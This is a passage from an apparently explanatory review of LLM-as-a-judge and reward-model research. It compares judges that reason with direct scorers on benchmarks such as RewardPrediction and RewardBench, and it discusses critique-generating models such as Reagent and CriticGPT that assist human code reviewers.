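| Judge | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
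|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.395 | 0.542 | 0.403 | 0.466 | 0.316 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.211 | 0.349 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.368 | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.324 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| Trained 1.5B scorer, no reasoning | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |

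Reasoning cut Qwen3-14B's overall error by 0.075, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.64 to 0.76. Nearly three quarters of the total reduction came from ScienceWorld and TextWorld. Error fell by 0.03 or less in AlfWorld and BlocksWorld.

In one respect, this is a cleaner test of writing than those with CLoud, ThinkPRM or GenPRM. Shen and colleagues didn't train either version of the judge, so the gain can't come from a teacher's critiques or from practice in writing them. Both versions also give their scores in the same form, a whole number from 0 to 100.

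However, the prompts differ in more than whether the model may reason. The direct prompt includes instructions to rely on intuition and base the score on the final state in the history, while the other includes instructions to review the history and evaluate progress "strictly". Some of the gain could come from these instructions, and keeping the rest of the wording constant would have ruled this out. It is also slightly unclear which model Shen and colleagues used, because their appendix gives Qwen-2.5-14B as its example for this ablation but their results list Qwen3-14B.

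The experiment also provides little evidence about critiques. Both prompts specify an output containing only the score, so whatever the model wrote in the reasoning condition was probably private thinking.

Raising gpt-oss-20b from low to medium reasoning effort lowered its error by only 0.002. Low effort still involves some reasoning, so this doesn't contradict the Qwen result. A short review of the history may be enough to judge progress, or the remaining error may come from targets that the model couldn't reproduce however long it reasoned. For instance, two expert runs can finish the same task in six and eight steps, which gives picking up the potato a different target in each.

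### Writing down the state and calculating the score

Reasoning effort mattered more in StateFactory, another method that Shen and colleagues tested. A language model writes a structured list of the objects in the environment and their attributes, such as the potato's location and temperature, and a similar list for the goal. A small text-embedding model, which turns phrases into vectors, then scores how closely the two lists match. With gpt-oss-20b writing the lists, the error was 0.36 at low effort and 0.30 at medium.

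The form of the text also made a large difference. When the embedding model compared the goal with the environment's raw output, the error was 0.57. It fell to 0.43 when the language model first rewrote that output as relevant plain sentences, to 0.35 when it grouped them by object, and to 0.30 when it separated each object's attributes. As in the decryption example by Xu and colleagues, the rewritten text made information usable for a limited observer. The embedding model can't infer from a page of description that the potato is hot but still in the kitchen, though it can compare two short phrases about a location.

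StateFactory also calculates its score from the written lists using a fixed formula. If the score is low, a developer can look up which attribute failed to match and know that this lowered it. If a judge instead writes a critique and then generates a number, there is no guarantee that the problems named in the critique lowered the score. Shen and colleagues did not test whether people find more errors when they can see the lists.

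### Training data did more than reasoning

The scorer in the last row of the table has 1.5 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Qwen3-14B. Shen and colleagues gave it an output layer that produces a number instead of text, and trained it on 175,000 pairs of partial runs, 35,000 from each environment, to give the run with the higher target a higher score. Its overall error was 0.282, which is 0.142 lower than Qwen3-14B's without reasoning. That reduction is nearly twice the one from switching on Qwen3-14B's reasoning.

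Versions trained in one environment did badly elsewhere, with an average error of 0.29 in their own environment and 0.60 in the other four.

With plenty of labels from the right environments, then, a judge can predict this target well without writing anything. But the scorer had an advantage that has little to do with understanding the tasks. Its training labels followed the same rule as the test labels, so it could learn what expert and random runs look like in each environment and how fast the target usually rises. Qwen3-14B had to guess what Shen and colleagues meant by progress. Even so, both versions of Qwen3-14B had lower errors than the scorer in BlocksWorld, where the scorer did worst.

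The experiment also doesn't show whether writing would help a judge that has this training. To test this, Shen and colleagues would have needed to train a second judge on the same labels and let it reason before scoring. The two gains might add up, or training might make the reasoning redundant. Based on these figures, a developer with labels from the environment where the agent will work should probably train a direct scorer first, and one without such labels should let the judge reason.

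### Progress and the chance of success

A target of $t/T$ assumes that every expert step brings the agent closer to success by the same amount, but steps often change the chance of success by different amounts. In the potato task, suppose the agent finds it hard to locate objects but easy to do anything with them afterwards. It succeeds 40 percent of the time from the start, because it often gives up before finding a potato. The targets below come from the benchmark, and the success rates are invented.

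| Step | Target | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the countertop and sees a potato | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Takes the potato | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Heats the potato | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Goes to the dining table | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Puts the potato on the table | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first step raises the chance of success by 53 percentage points but the target by only 17. No difficult work remains after it, so the other five steps together add 7 points to the chance of success and 83 to the target. A judge that scored the first step 0.17 would measure progress correctly but underestimate step value by 0.76.

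The random runs have the opposite problem. In the benchmark's failed attempt at this task, the agent looks at a stove burner, opens an empty drawer and visits a toaster. None of this does harm. If the same agent took over from there, it would still succeed about 40 percent of the time, but the benchmark sets the target at 0.

A judge whose scores exactly matched these success rates would have an EPIC distance of about 0.26 on this pair of runs, if the calculation pools them and includes the idle step after the expert's last one. A crude judge that gives every expert step 1 and every random step 0 would get 0.29. On this benchmark, a perfect judge of step value would therefore score only slightly better than one that merely detected random behavior.

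The targets also don't depend on which agent continues the run. An agent that doesn't know the command for heating food has almost no chance of success when it reaches the microwave, but the target there is still 0.50. And because every run is either an expert's or random, the benchmark has hardly any steps where a fairly competent agent makes a mistake and may or may not recover, which are the steps a judge would most often have to assess in practice.

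This affects how far the reasoning result applies to step value. A judge can work out progress by listing what the task requires and ticking off what the agent has done. Shen and colleagues found that the models' reasoning did roughly this, tracking the state and extracting the goals at each step, and that the judges did relatively well in TextWorld, where the tasks resemble checklists. To estimate the chance of success, though, a judge would need to know how good the agent is at finding potatoes, and the history gives only limited evidence about that. Reasoning could still help, as it did for the critics that Shan and colleagues trained to estimate value in maths, but RewardPrediction doesn't show that it does for agents.

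Progress can still be a useful guide to action, because the action that gets closest to the goal is often also the one most likely to lead to success. When Shen and colleagues used StateFactory to rank an agent's candidate actions, the agent's success rate rose from 34 to 56 percent in AlfWorld, from 23 to 35 percent in ScienceWorld and from 85 to 93 percent in BlocksWorld. The baseline agent did no such ranking, so another kind of judge might have helped as much.

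### Predicting when a person will step in

Reasoning had less consistent effects in a different test with web agents. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with a browser agent that they could pause or take over from at any time. They then had models predict whether the user would intervene at each action the agent proposed. Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set.

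Besides accuracy, Guo and colleagues report a timing score for each intervention:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(1)}\;\sigma\Big(\mathbb{I}-0.2\sum_i d_i^2\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is the number of steps between an earlier false alarm and the real intervention. The table compares predictions with and without reasoning, using either zero or two worked examples in the prompt.

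| Model | Examples | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with | Timing, without | Timing, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 0.681 | 0.697 | 0.293 | 0.164 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 0.749 | 0.721 | 0.149 | 0.158 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.681 | 0.689 | 0.262 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.586 | 0.641 | 0.287 | 0.243 |

In the first row, reasoning made Claude slightly more accurate, by four steps out of 251, but nearly halved its timing score. Judging from the published precision and recall, reasoning removed six false alarms but also lost two correctly predicted interventions. That is a poor trade if the purpose is to know when to consult the user. Accuracy is a bad measure of that anyway, because a model that never predicts an intervention would be right 85.3 percent of the time.

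Guo and colleagues suggest that people often intervene by intuition, so a model that has to justify its decision first becomes hesitant and reacts too late. They did not test this explanation, and the other rows make it less convincing. With two examples in the prompt, the pattern for Claude reversed, and reasoning lowered accuracy but slightly improved the timing score. For Gemini, reasoning lowered the timing score in both cases, but by less. With two examples, it also helped Gemini find 21 interventions instead of 19, with fewer false alarms.

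The timing score is hard to interpret. The published formula gives a model that never predicts an intervention a score of $\sigma(0)/\sigma(1)\approx0.68$, but Guo and colleagues list that model's score as 0. They presumably apply another rule to missed interventions, and the results may depend on it.

Interventions are also only loosely related to step value. Some users stepped in because the agent had made a mistake, others because they had a preference they hadn't mentioned or wanted to handle a delicate step themselves. A user may take over just before the end of a task that the agent would almost certainly have completed.

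Training again helped more than reasoning did. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 27B, an open-weight model, on 1,247 steps from the same dataset and had it answer without reasoning. Its timing score rose from 0.187 to 0.303, slightly above the best Claude or Gemini result.

### WebArbiter: justifying a choice between actions

RewardPrediction's judges rate one run at a time. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that compares possible next actions in a web browser. The judge derives principles for the situation, uses them to write a structured justification, and ends with a verdict on which action would do most to complete the task. In training, it first imitates a teacher's reasoning, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for the right verdict, partly to correct the teacher's biases.

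This target is closer to step value than progress so far is, because it concerns what the action will do for the task. But the verdict only ranks the actions and doesn't show how far apart their values are.

The accompanying benchmark has 1,150 situations from four web environments and 4,600 pairs of actions. *WebArbiter* picked the best action 76.7 percent of the time when built on Qwen3-8B, 72.6 percent on the 4B model from the same family, and 59.1 percent on the older Qwen2.5-3B. All three versions write justifications, so the differences between them reflect the base model and don't show what the justifications contribute. A rationale ablation could test that by training the 8B version on the same pairs to give only the verdict.

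### Critiques as guidance for the agent

A critique can also help without affecting any score, if the agent reads it and tries again. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8B judge trained to read an agent's whole run and write its private reasoning, a short critique and a score from 0 to 1. In the paper's simplest system, Reagent-C, an agent based on Qwen3-8B answers a question, reads the critique and answers again. The agent has no additional training, and the judge doesn't see the correct answer.

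The second answers were better on all twelve benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of them.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B alone | After reading the critique |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, text questions (web search and tools) | 21.4 | 25.2 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding information on websites) | 29.0 | 35.5 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 46.7 | 56.7 |

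Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. The improvement is about four of the 103 questions in GAIA's text set and three of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

Fan and colleagues report that when Qwen3-8B had three independent attempts at each GAIA question, at least one was right 24.3 percent of the time. A single retry with a critique did about as well, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But much of the improvement may come from the agent rereading its first attempt, which could help even without a critique. They did not test this possibility.

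Two of their examples illustrate the difference. In the first, the agent has to find out how powerful an explosion was according to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, then name an American nuclear test of the same size. It guesses 5 megatons from search results and names the wrong test. The critique correctly points out that the agent never opened the *Britannica* article. On its second attempt, the agent opens the article, finds a figure of 15 megatons and names the right test.

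In the second example, four painters each work three eighths of a day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one worked. The right answer is 189, but the agent divides by four and gets 47.25. The critique misses this mistake. Its only criticism is that one of the agent's programs didn't print its result, and it adds that the agent "already had the answer". The agent still gets the right answer when it tries again, because it reconsiders whether to divide by four. This counts as a success for Reagent-C, even though anyone who relied on the critique to check the first answer would have accepted a wrong one.

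The design of Reagent-C makes the point in general. If $q$ is the question, $o_1$ the first attempt and $c$ the critique, the agent draws its second attempt from

$$o_2\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q,o_1,c)$$

The judge's score doesn't appear in this expression, so Fan and colleagues would have found the same improvement if they had replaced every score with a random number.

A useful critique can even make a score less accurate, because it changes the agent's chance of success. In the jacket example, the agent that had chosen size L would still succeed 70 percent of the time without a critique, so a score of 0.7 was right. If the agent reads that it has chosen the wrong size, it will probably correct the mistake at once, and its chance of success may rise to 95 percent, which would make 0.7 too low. A judge whose critiques will reach the agent would have to include their effect in its forecast.

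Fan and colleagues tested the score separately by using it as a reward in training. One agent was rewarded only for correct final answers. Another, Reagent-R, also received 0.3 times the judge's score. This additional reward raised accuracy from 34.0 to 36.9 percent on GAIA's text questions and from 32 to 41 percent on xbench, a set of difficult search tasks. It made no useful difference on grade-school maths (94.5 against 94.1 percent).

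These gains suggest that the scores contain some information about which runs are better, but they don't show that the scores predict success. The judge was trained on ratings from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which was instructed to grade the quality of the reasoning and tool use. It was never trained on rollouts to predict success. Every version of the judge also writes its reasoning and critique before the score, so the results can't show whether a judge that gave only the score would have provided a worse reward.

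## Prompted judges that score worse after reasoning

In the RewardPrediction tests, Qwen3-14B judged progress better with reasoning than without, even though Shen and colleagues hadn't trained it as a judge. Other untrained judges do worse when they reason. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four language models score answers with and without first writing a short explanation. When the researchers took the mean of each judge's score distribution, the judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

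These tests compare judges' scores with human preferences between whole answers, not with step values. But the proposed cause is an effect of writing on the judge's later scores, and it could affect step values just as much.

### The most likely score and the mean score

Before a language model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A judge that has to give a whole number from 1 to 9 therefore has a probability $p(k)$ for each score $k$, and there are two simple ways to turn these into one number:

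$$s_{\text{mode}}=\arg\max_k p(k)\qquad\qquad s_{\text{mean}}=\sum_{k=1}^{9}k\,p(k)$$

The first is the score that the model would normally print. The second requires access to the probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including the specialist judge Prometheus-2-7B. The test pairs came from RewardBench and from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions with human preferences. They used only the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. The models scored either one answer at a time or both answers in one prompt. A judge earned one point for ranking a pair correctly and half a point for a tie. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench when the models scored one answer at a time.

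| Judge | Most likely score, explains first | Most likely score, direct | Mean score, explains first | Mean score, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when using the mean score and 1.4 points when using the most likely score. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed.

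The 40 comparisons cover four judges, two ways of scoring, and five sets of pairs (RewardBench's four categories and MT-Bench). Direct scoring won all eight comparisons on maths and code, where explanations should help most if the argument from computation is right. Explaining won more often only on safety, by four to three with one tie. But many of the 40 differences are small, and Wang and colleagues used only one prompt for explanations in each setting.

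### How an explanation narrows the scores

In an invented example, a judge rates two steps of an agent's run from 1 to 9. Answering directly, it gives the first step a 60 percent chance of a 3 and a 40 percent chance of a 4, for a mean of 3.4. It gives the second an 80 percent chance of a 3 and a 20 percent chance of a 4, for a mean of 3.2. The most likely score is 3 for both steps, but the first has a higher mean.

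If the judge writes an explanation first, it might call each step "adequate but slow" and then give each a 3 with near certainty. Both means are now about 3.0, so neither readout can separate the steps. The explanation left out whatever led the judge to favor the first step, and the score follows the explanation.

Wang and colleagues call this effect sharpening. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.82 points on the nine-point scale when it answered directly and 0.31 when it wrote an explanation first. Llama's fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

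Their figures on ties show what the narrower distributions cost. When Llama answered directly, its most likely scores tied on 35 percent of RewardBench pairs, and the means picked the better answer in 69 percent of those. Since a tie earns half a point, breaking these ties was worth

$$0.35\times(0.69-0.50)\approx 0.067$$

or 6.7 percentage points, nearly all of the difference between Llama's two readouts. After an explanation, only 27 percent of pairs tied, but the means were right in just 60 percent of them, which is worth 2.7 points. The judge lost much of its information about close pairs.

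A finer scale preserves some of it. With scores from 1 to 99, Llama's accuracy after explaining rose from 72.7 to 75.9 percent, while its direct accuracy stayed at 79.3. On this scale, GPT-4o was more accurate with explanations (87.4 percent) than without them (86.7 percent). This reversal may be an artifact, because OpenAI's interface gives the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, which left out about a tenth of the probability in GPT-4o's direct judgments.

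The spread that remains in a judge's scores after sharpening is still somewhat related to how much human judges disagree. On MT-Bench, the rank correlation between the two was 0.21 for both GPT-4o and Llama after an explanation. Without one, it was 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Llama.

### What averaging can and can't restore

An explanation may not remove a judge's uncertainty so much as move it. If $S$ is the score and $Z$ the explanation, the total variance of the score for a given input $x$ is

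$$\mathrm{Var}(S\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid x,Z)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid x,Z]\big)$$

The first term is the spread left after the judge has written a particular explanation, and the second is how much the judgment varies from one explanation to another. Wang and colleagues generated one explanation per judgment, always choosing the most probable token, so they measured only the first term, and the second may have been large.

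In the example, suppose the judge samples its explanations at random. For the first step, 60 percent of them end in a 3 and 40 percent in a 4. For the second, 80 percent end in a 3 and 20 percent in a 4. With one explanation per step, the judge ranks the steps correctly 32 percent of the time, ties them 56 percent and reverses them 12 percent. If it averages sixteen independent explanations per step, it ranks them correctly 86 percent of the time. The direct mean ranks them correctly every time, without explanations.

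There is some evidence from another task that uncertainty does move in this way. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measures the confidence of models that answer questions about images. The probability that a model assigned to its answer was usually less well calibrated after reasoning. For one model on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But when confidence was measured as the share of sampled answers that agreed, reasoning improved calibration in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison. The parallel is loose, because these models were answering questions rather than judging, and reasoning also changes how often they are right.

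Averaging helps only with errors that differ from one critique to the next. Let $q$ be a step's true value, $s(Z)$ the score after critique $Z$, and $m$ the average of $s(Z)$ over all the critiques that the judge might write. The expected squared error of an average over $n$ independent critiques is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar s_n-q)^2\big]=(m-q)^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s(Z))}{n}$$

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the error the critiques share and which averaging can't reduce. The second is the variance, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of critiques.

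The jacket step has a value of 0.7. If nearly all the judge's critiques treat the wrong size as a serious failure, the scores might average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single score then has an expected squared error of 0.26, and averaging sixteen scores only reduces it to 0.2506. But if half the critiques mentioned that the basket page displays the size and led to a score of 0.9, while the other half led to 0.5, the scores would average 0.7. Averaging sixteen would then reduce the expected squared error from 0.04 to 0.0025.

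A direct scorer that reports its mean has no sampling noise, so its error is all bias. Writing critiques is more accurate than this scorer only if the critiques reduce squared bias by more than the variance they add. CLoud's small gain from averaging suggests that bias made up most of its error. Wang and colleagues did not try averaging, so nobody knows how much of their 6.5-point gap averaging would close.

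### Choosing a winner instead of scoring

Wang and colleagues also had the judges compare two answers and name the better one, without scoring either. They asked each judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaged the probabilities. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting verdicts.

| Judge | RewardBench, explains first | RewardBench, direct | MT-Bench, explains first | MT-Bench, direct |
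|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 |

Explanations helped all three of the smaller models when they compared two answers. The largest effect was on MT-Bench, where Prometheus's accuracy fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent without an explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is more demanding, so for small models the benefit of reasoning outweighs the information lost from the distribution.

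That can't be the whole explanation for Prometheus, because guessing would get 50 percent. Its 33.4 percent accuracy means its verdicts contained some information about which answer was better, since reversing them would make about two thirds correct. When Prometheus scored each answer in the pair instead, still without an explanation, it got 80.9 percent. It could evidently assess the answers without reasoning but had trouble naming the winner. To get direct verdicts from the open-weight models, Wang and colleagues supplied the opening words of the reply and read the verdict from the next token. Prometheus may have done badly because this format was unfamiliar.

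A large effect in a rationale ablation doesn't necessarily mean that the judge needed to reason, because it may only have needed an easier way to answer.

### Two studies that favor reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (September 2025) also uses RewardBench, but its judges are Qwen3 models with built-in thinking that can be turned on or off. The prompts were otherwise the same. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and chose the better one. The table shows their accuracy without and with thinking.

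| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 / 83.0 | 44.5 / 46.6 | 47.8 / 48.1 | 51.5 / 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 60.1 | 71.6 / 71.7 | 65.8 / 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 / 96.1 | 60.1 / 78.8 | 84.2 / 87.7 | 77.1 / 96.1 |

Every score was higher with thinking, and each model's average rose by about ten points. The largest consistent gains were on maths and code, the category in which Wang and colleagues found direct scoring better in every comparison. Thinking took 1.3 to 4.3 times as much computation as answering directly. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead took at least seven times as much and raised the 4B model's average by only 4.5 points.

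Safety was an exception here too. A written checklist of what makes a response safe raised the 4B model to 95.3 percent without thinking, compared with 87.7 percent with thinking and no checklist. When a task has a known standard, stating it can apparently raise a judge's score more than letting the judge reason.

The second study, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025), measures consistency instead of accuracy. For each of 650 questions, thirteen judges compared every pair of six answers in both orders. In the hard set, one model wrote all six answers, so the differences between them are small. The table shows how often seven of the thirteen judges changed their verdict in the hard set when the two answers swapped places.

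| Judge | Explains first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4% | 55.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |

On the easy set, removing the explanation made ten of the thirteen judges less consistent. On the hard set, it made seven less consistent and six more consistent. The researchers conclude that weaker judges need the explanation while the strongest can do without it. The table supports this only loosely. GPT-4o-mini, one of the less consistent judges, improved without explanations. Qwen3-4B was unaffected, while the much larger Qwen3-30B did far worse.

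The ablation may not have removed all the reasoning, because an instruction to output only the verdict doesn't necessarily stop a reasoning model such as Gemini-2.5-Pro from thinking privately first. That may be why its score didn't drop, but it wouldn't explain why DeepSeek-V3-0324, an ordinary chat model, improved.

Writing also helped when a judge first wrote its criteria for a question and then applied them to every pair of answers. This reduced order-dependent verdicts by 16.1 percent. The benefit presumably came from keeping the criteria constant, since a judge that writes a new explanation for each pair can change its criteria each time.

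### Why the studies disagree

How a verdict or score is taken from the judge's probabilities explains part of the disagreement. The Qwen3 judges sampled a verdict, so a direct judge that gave the right answer a 60 percent probability would sometimes choose the wrong one. But this handicap seems small, because combining several direct verdicts, at three times the computation, raised the 4B model's average accuracy by only 0.9 points. In Wang and colleagues' scoring tests, direct judges won 26 comparisons to 12, with two ties, even when the most likely score was used instead of the mean, though using the mean made their advantage larger.

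Model size explains less. When Wang and colleagues' judges scored answers, explanations hurt the small models most, but explanations helped those same models when they picked a winner. The Qwen3 judges are even smaller, and they all benefited. In the consistency tests, size didn't predict which judges needed explanations.

The form of the task is a better explanation. The Qwen3 judges had to name a winner, and Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning helped small models when they had to do so. On maths and code, explaining first raised Llama's accuracy from 64.6 to 78.3 percent. That gain of 13.7 points is not far below the Qwen3 judges' 19 to 21. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their titles and headline figures suggest.

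However, the form of the task can't explain the RewardPrediction result, where Qwen3-14B scored one run at a time and still did better with reasoning. Qwen3's developers trained it to think at length, while Wang and colleagues asked older chat models for a short explanation. That training may teach a model to reconsider its first impression instead of justifying it. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied the training or the length of the reasoning while keeping the model fixed. Differences in the prompts could also have contributed.

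The choice of metric can reverse a result even for a single judge. When GPT-4o named winners on MT-Bench, explaining first raised its accuracy from 85.9 to 87.3 percent but also raised the squared error of its predictions from 0.101 to 0.136. It was much too confident when it was wrong. The explanation was useful for choosing between two candidate steps but harmful for estimating a probability.

Position effects show the same pattern. With thinking, 91.3 percent of Qwen3-4B's verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped, up from 83.4 percent without it. When GPT-4o named winners on RewardBench, explanations barely changed the average difference between its judgments in the two orders but more than doubled the average squared difference, from 0.037 to 0.083, so its judgments may have differed less often but by more.

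Consistency is an even weaker guide to accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer or calls every pair a tie is perfectly consistent. Among the thirteen judges, the less consistent ones made more errors on questions with known answers. But this comparison between models doesn't show that a particular judge becomes more accurate when removing its explanation makes it more consistent.

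### Forecasting success before and after reasoning

Overconfidence is a more serious problem when judging step value than when choosing between answers, because step value is a forecast. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that larger reasoning budgets make language models overconfident. But confidence can refer to different things before and after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) introduces a training method in which a reasoning model states its confidence twice. Before thinking, the model forecasts whether it can solve the question, and the training target comes from a group of attempts. Afterwards, it forecasts whether the particular answer it reached is correct.

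The first forecast is close to step value at the start of a task, because it estimates how often a given model succeeds from there. The second should usually be more extreme. If a model solves a question in 60 percent of its attempts, its confidence beforehand should be 0.6. After an attempt $z$, it might reasonably be 0.95 or 0.1, as long as the average works out:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(\text{correct}\mid x,z)\big]$$

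More confidence after reasoning is justified here because the attempt has already determined the answer. When a judge critiques an agent's step, the outcome is still open because the agent has yet to take its remaining steps. But the judge may solve the task itself while writing the critique, and then report how confident it is in its own solution instead of how likely the agent is to find one. None of these studies tests this possibility. If judges do this, they would be especially likely to overestimate weak agents on tasks that the judges find easy.

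*CALIBER* reports better calibration in maths and question answering, without much loss in task performance, when each forecast is trained on its own target. Shan and colleagues trained generative critics on actual outcomes, and these also estimated success rates more accurately than direct critics did, even though they wrote before scoring. Training on outcomes therefore seems able to correct overconfidence after reasoning.

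Without such training, developers can still rescale a judge's probabilities to match observed success rates. This may correct overconfidence, but it can't restore distinctions the judge has lost. If two steps both score 3.0, any rescaling will give them the same value.

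## CriticGPT: what critiques do for the people who check

Researchers at OpenAI have twice given written critiques to people and counted the errors they caught, which none of the experiments described so far did. The first study, in 2022, used summaries, and the second, in 2024, used computer code and a system called CriticGPT. In both, a human reviewer read the critique and made the final judgment.

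### More flaws found in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries. Paid labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. Labelers who saw critiques listed about 50 percent more flaws. When the model itself had written the summaries, labelers working alone found flaws in 54 percent of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those who saw critiques found flaws in 78 percent and gave an average rating of 4.9.

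A longer list could just mean that labelers accepted false complaints. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and later referee the complaints about them. Labelers with critiques found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those without. The referees accepted similar shares of the complaints, 71 percent from labelers with critiques and 73 percent from those without, so the number of valid complaints per summary was higher with critiques (0.96) than without (0.62). Most of the extra flaws were minor, though labelers also found more serious ones.

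### Flaws a model can detect but not describe

Saunders and colleagues also measured how much of what the model could detect about an answer appeared in its critiques. The same model could serve as a direct scorer, indicating whether an answer contained a flaw without describing it. The researchers calculated the score from the relative probability of "yes" and "no", as in ThinkPRM. To compare the score with the critiques, they had the model write two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. The first kept the answer with the lower flaw score. The second had the model critique both answers, asked a person how valid and severe each critique was, and kept the answer with the milder criticism. If the score picks better answers than the critiques do, it reflects something the critiques did not convey.

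This happened with summaries and with a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where the model must make every clause of a formula true. The opposite happened with adding six-digit numbers and with reading-comprehension questions, where using the critiques to pick answers gave better ones. A program, rather than a person, checked the critiques in the three tasks other than summaries. For summaries, the gap was about the same size in small and large models.

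The test favors critiques because the person or program rejects the false ones, while nobody checks the score. This may explain part of their success in the other two tasks, and it makes the opposite result for summaries more striking. But the extra information in a score isn't always about flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries tend to be poor. That would improve its predictions, but it isn't a legitimate criticism of the summary.

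A direct score can therefore reflect knowledge that the text leaves out. Wang and colleagues also give this as the reason their judges did worse after writing an explanation. The missing knowledge could matter a lot for step value. In the jacket example, a direct score of 0.65 might reflect how often agents notice a wrong size before they pay. A list of flaws would naturally leave that out, because it is a reason to be optimistic about the step.

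### How CriticGPT learns to criticize code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from critiquing summaries to critiquing Python code, and from training by imitation to training by reinforcement learning. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reads a programming question and an answer, quotes passages from the code and comments on what is wrong with each.

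To train such a critic, developers need to know which critiques are good, but the contractors who rated them often disagreed, especially when they had no particular bug to look for. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule.

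Each contractor then compared three model-written critiques of the altered code with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rating, and CriticGPT learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The reward model scores the critique, not the code, so this process doesn't estimate how likely the code is to work.

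A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search. The software makes CriticGPT begin a new quotation from the code, which forces it to raise another complaint. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of those in four ways. After four rounds, it has $4+8+8+8=28$ critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

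$$\text{reward model's score}+\lambda\times\text{number of quoted passages}$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a longer critique that covers more problems but contains more false alarms. The standard setting produces about four quotations.

### What the critiques found

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues suggest that the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because some did not know particular libraries. They add that better human reviewers surely exist.

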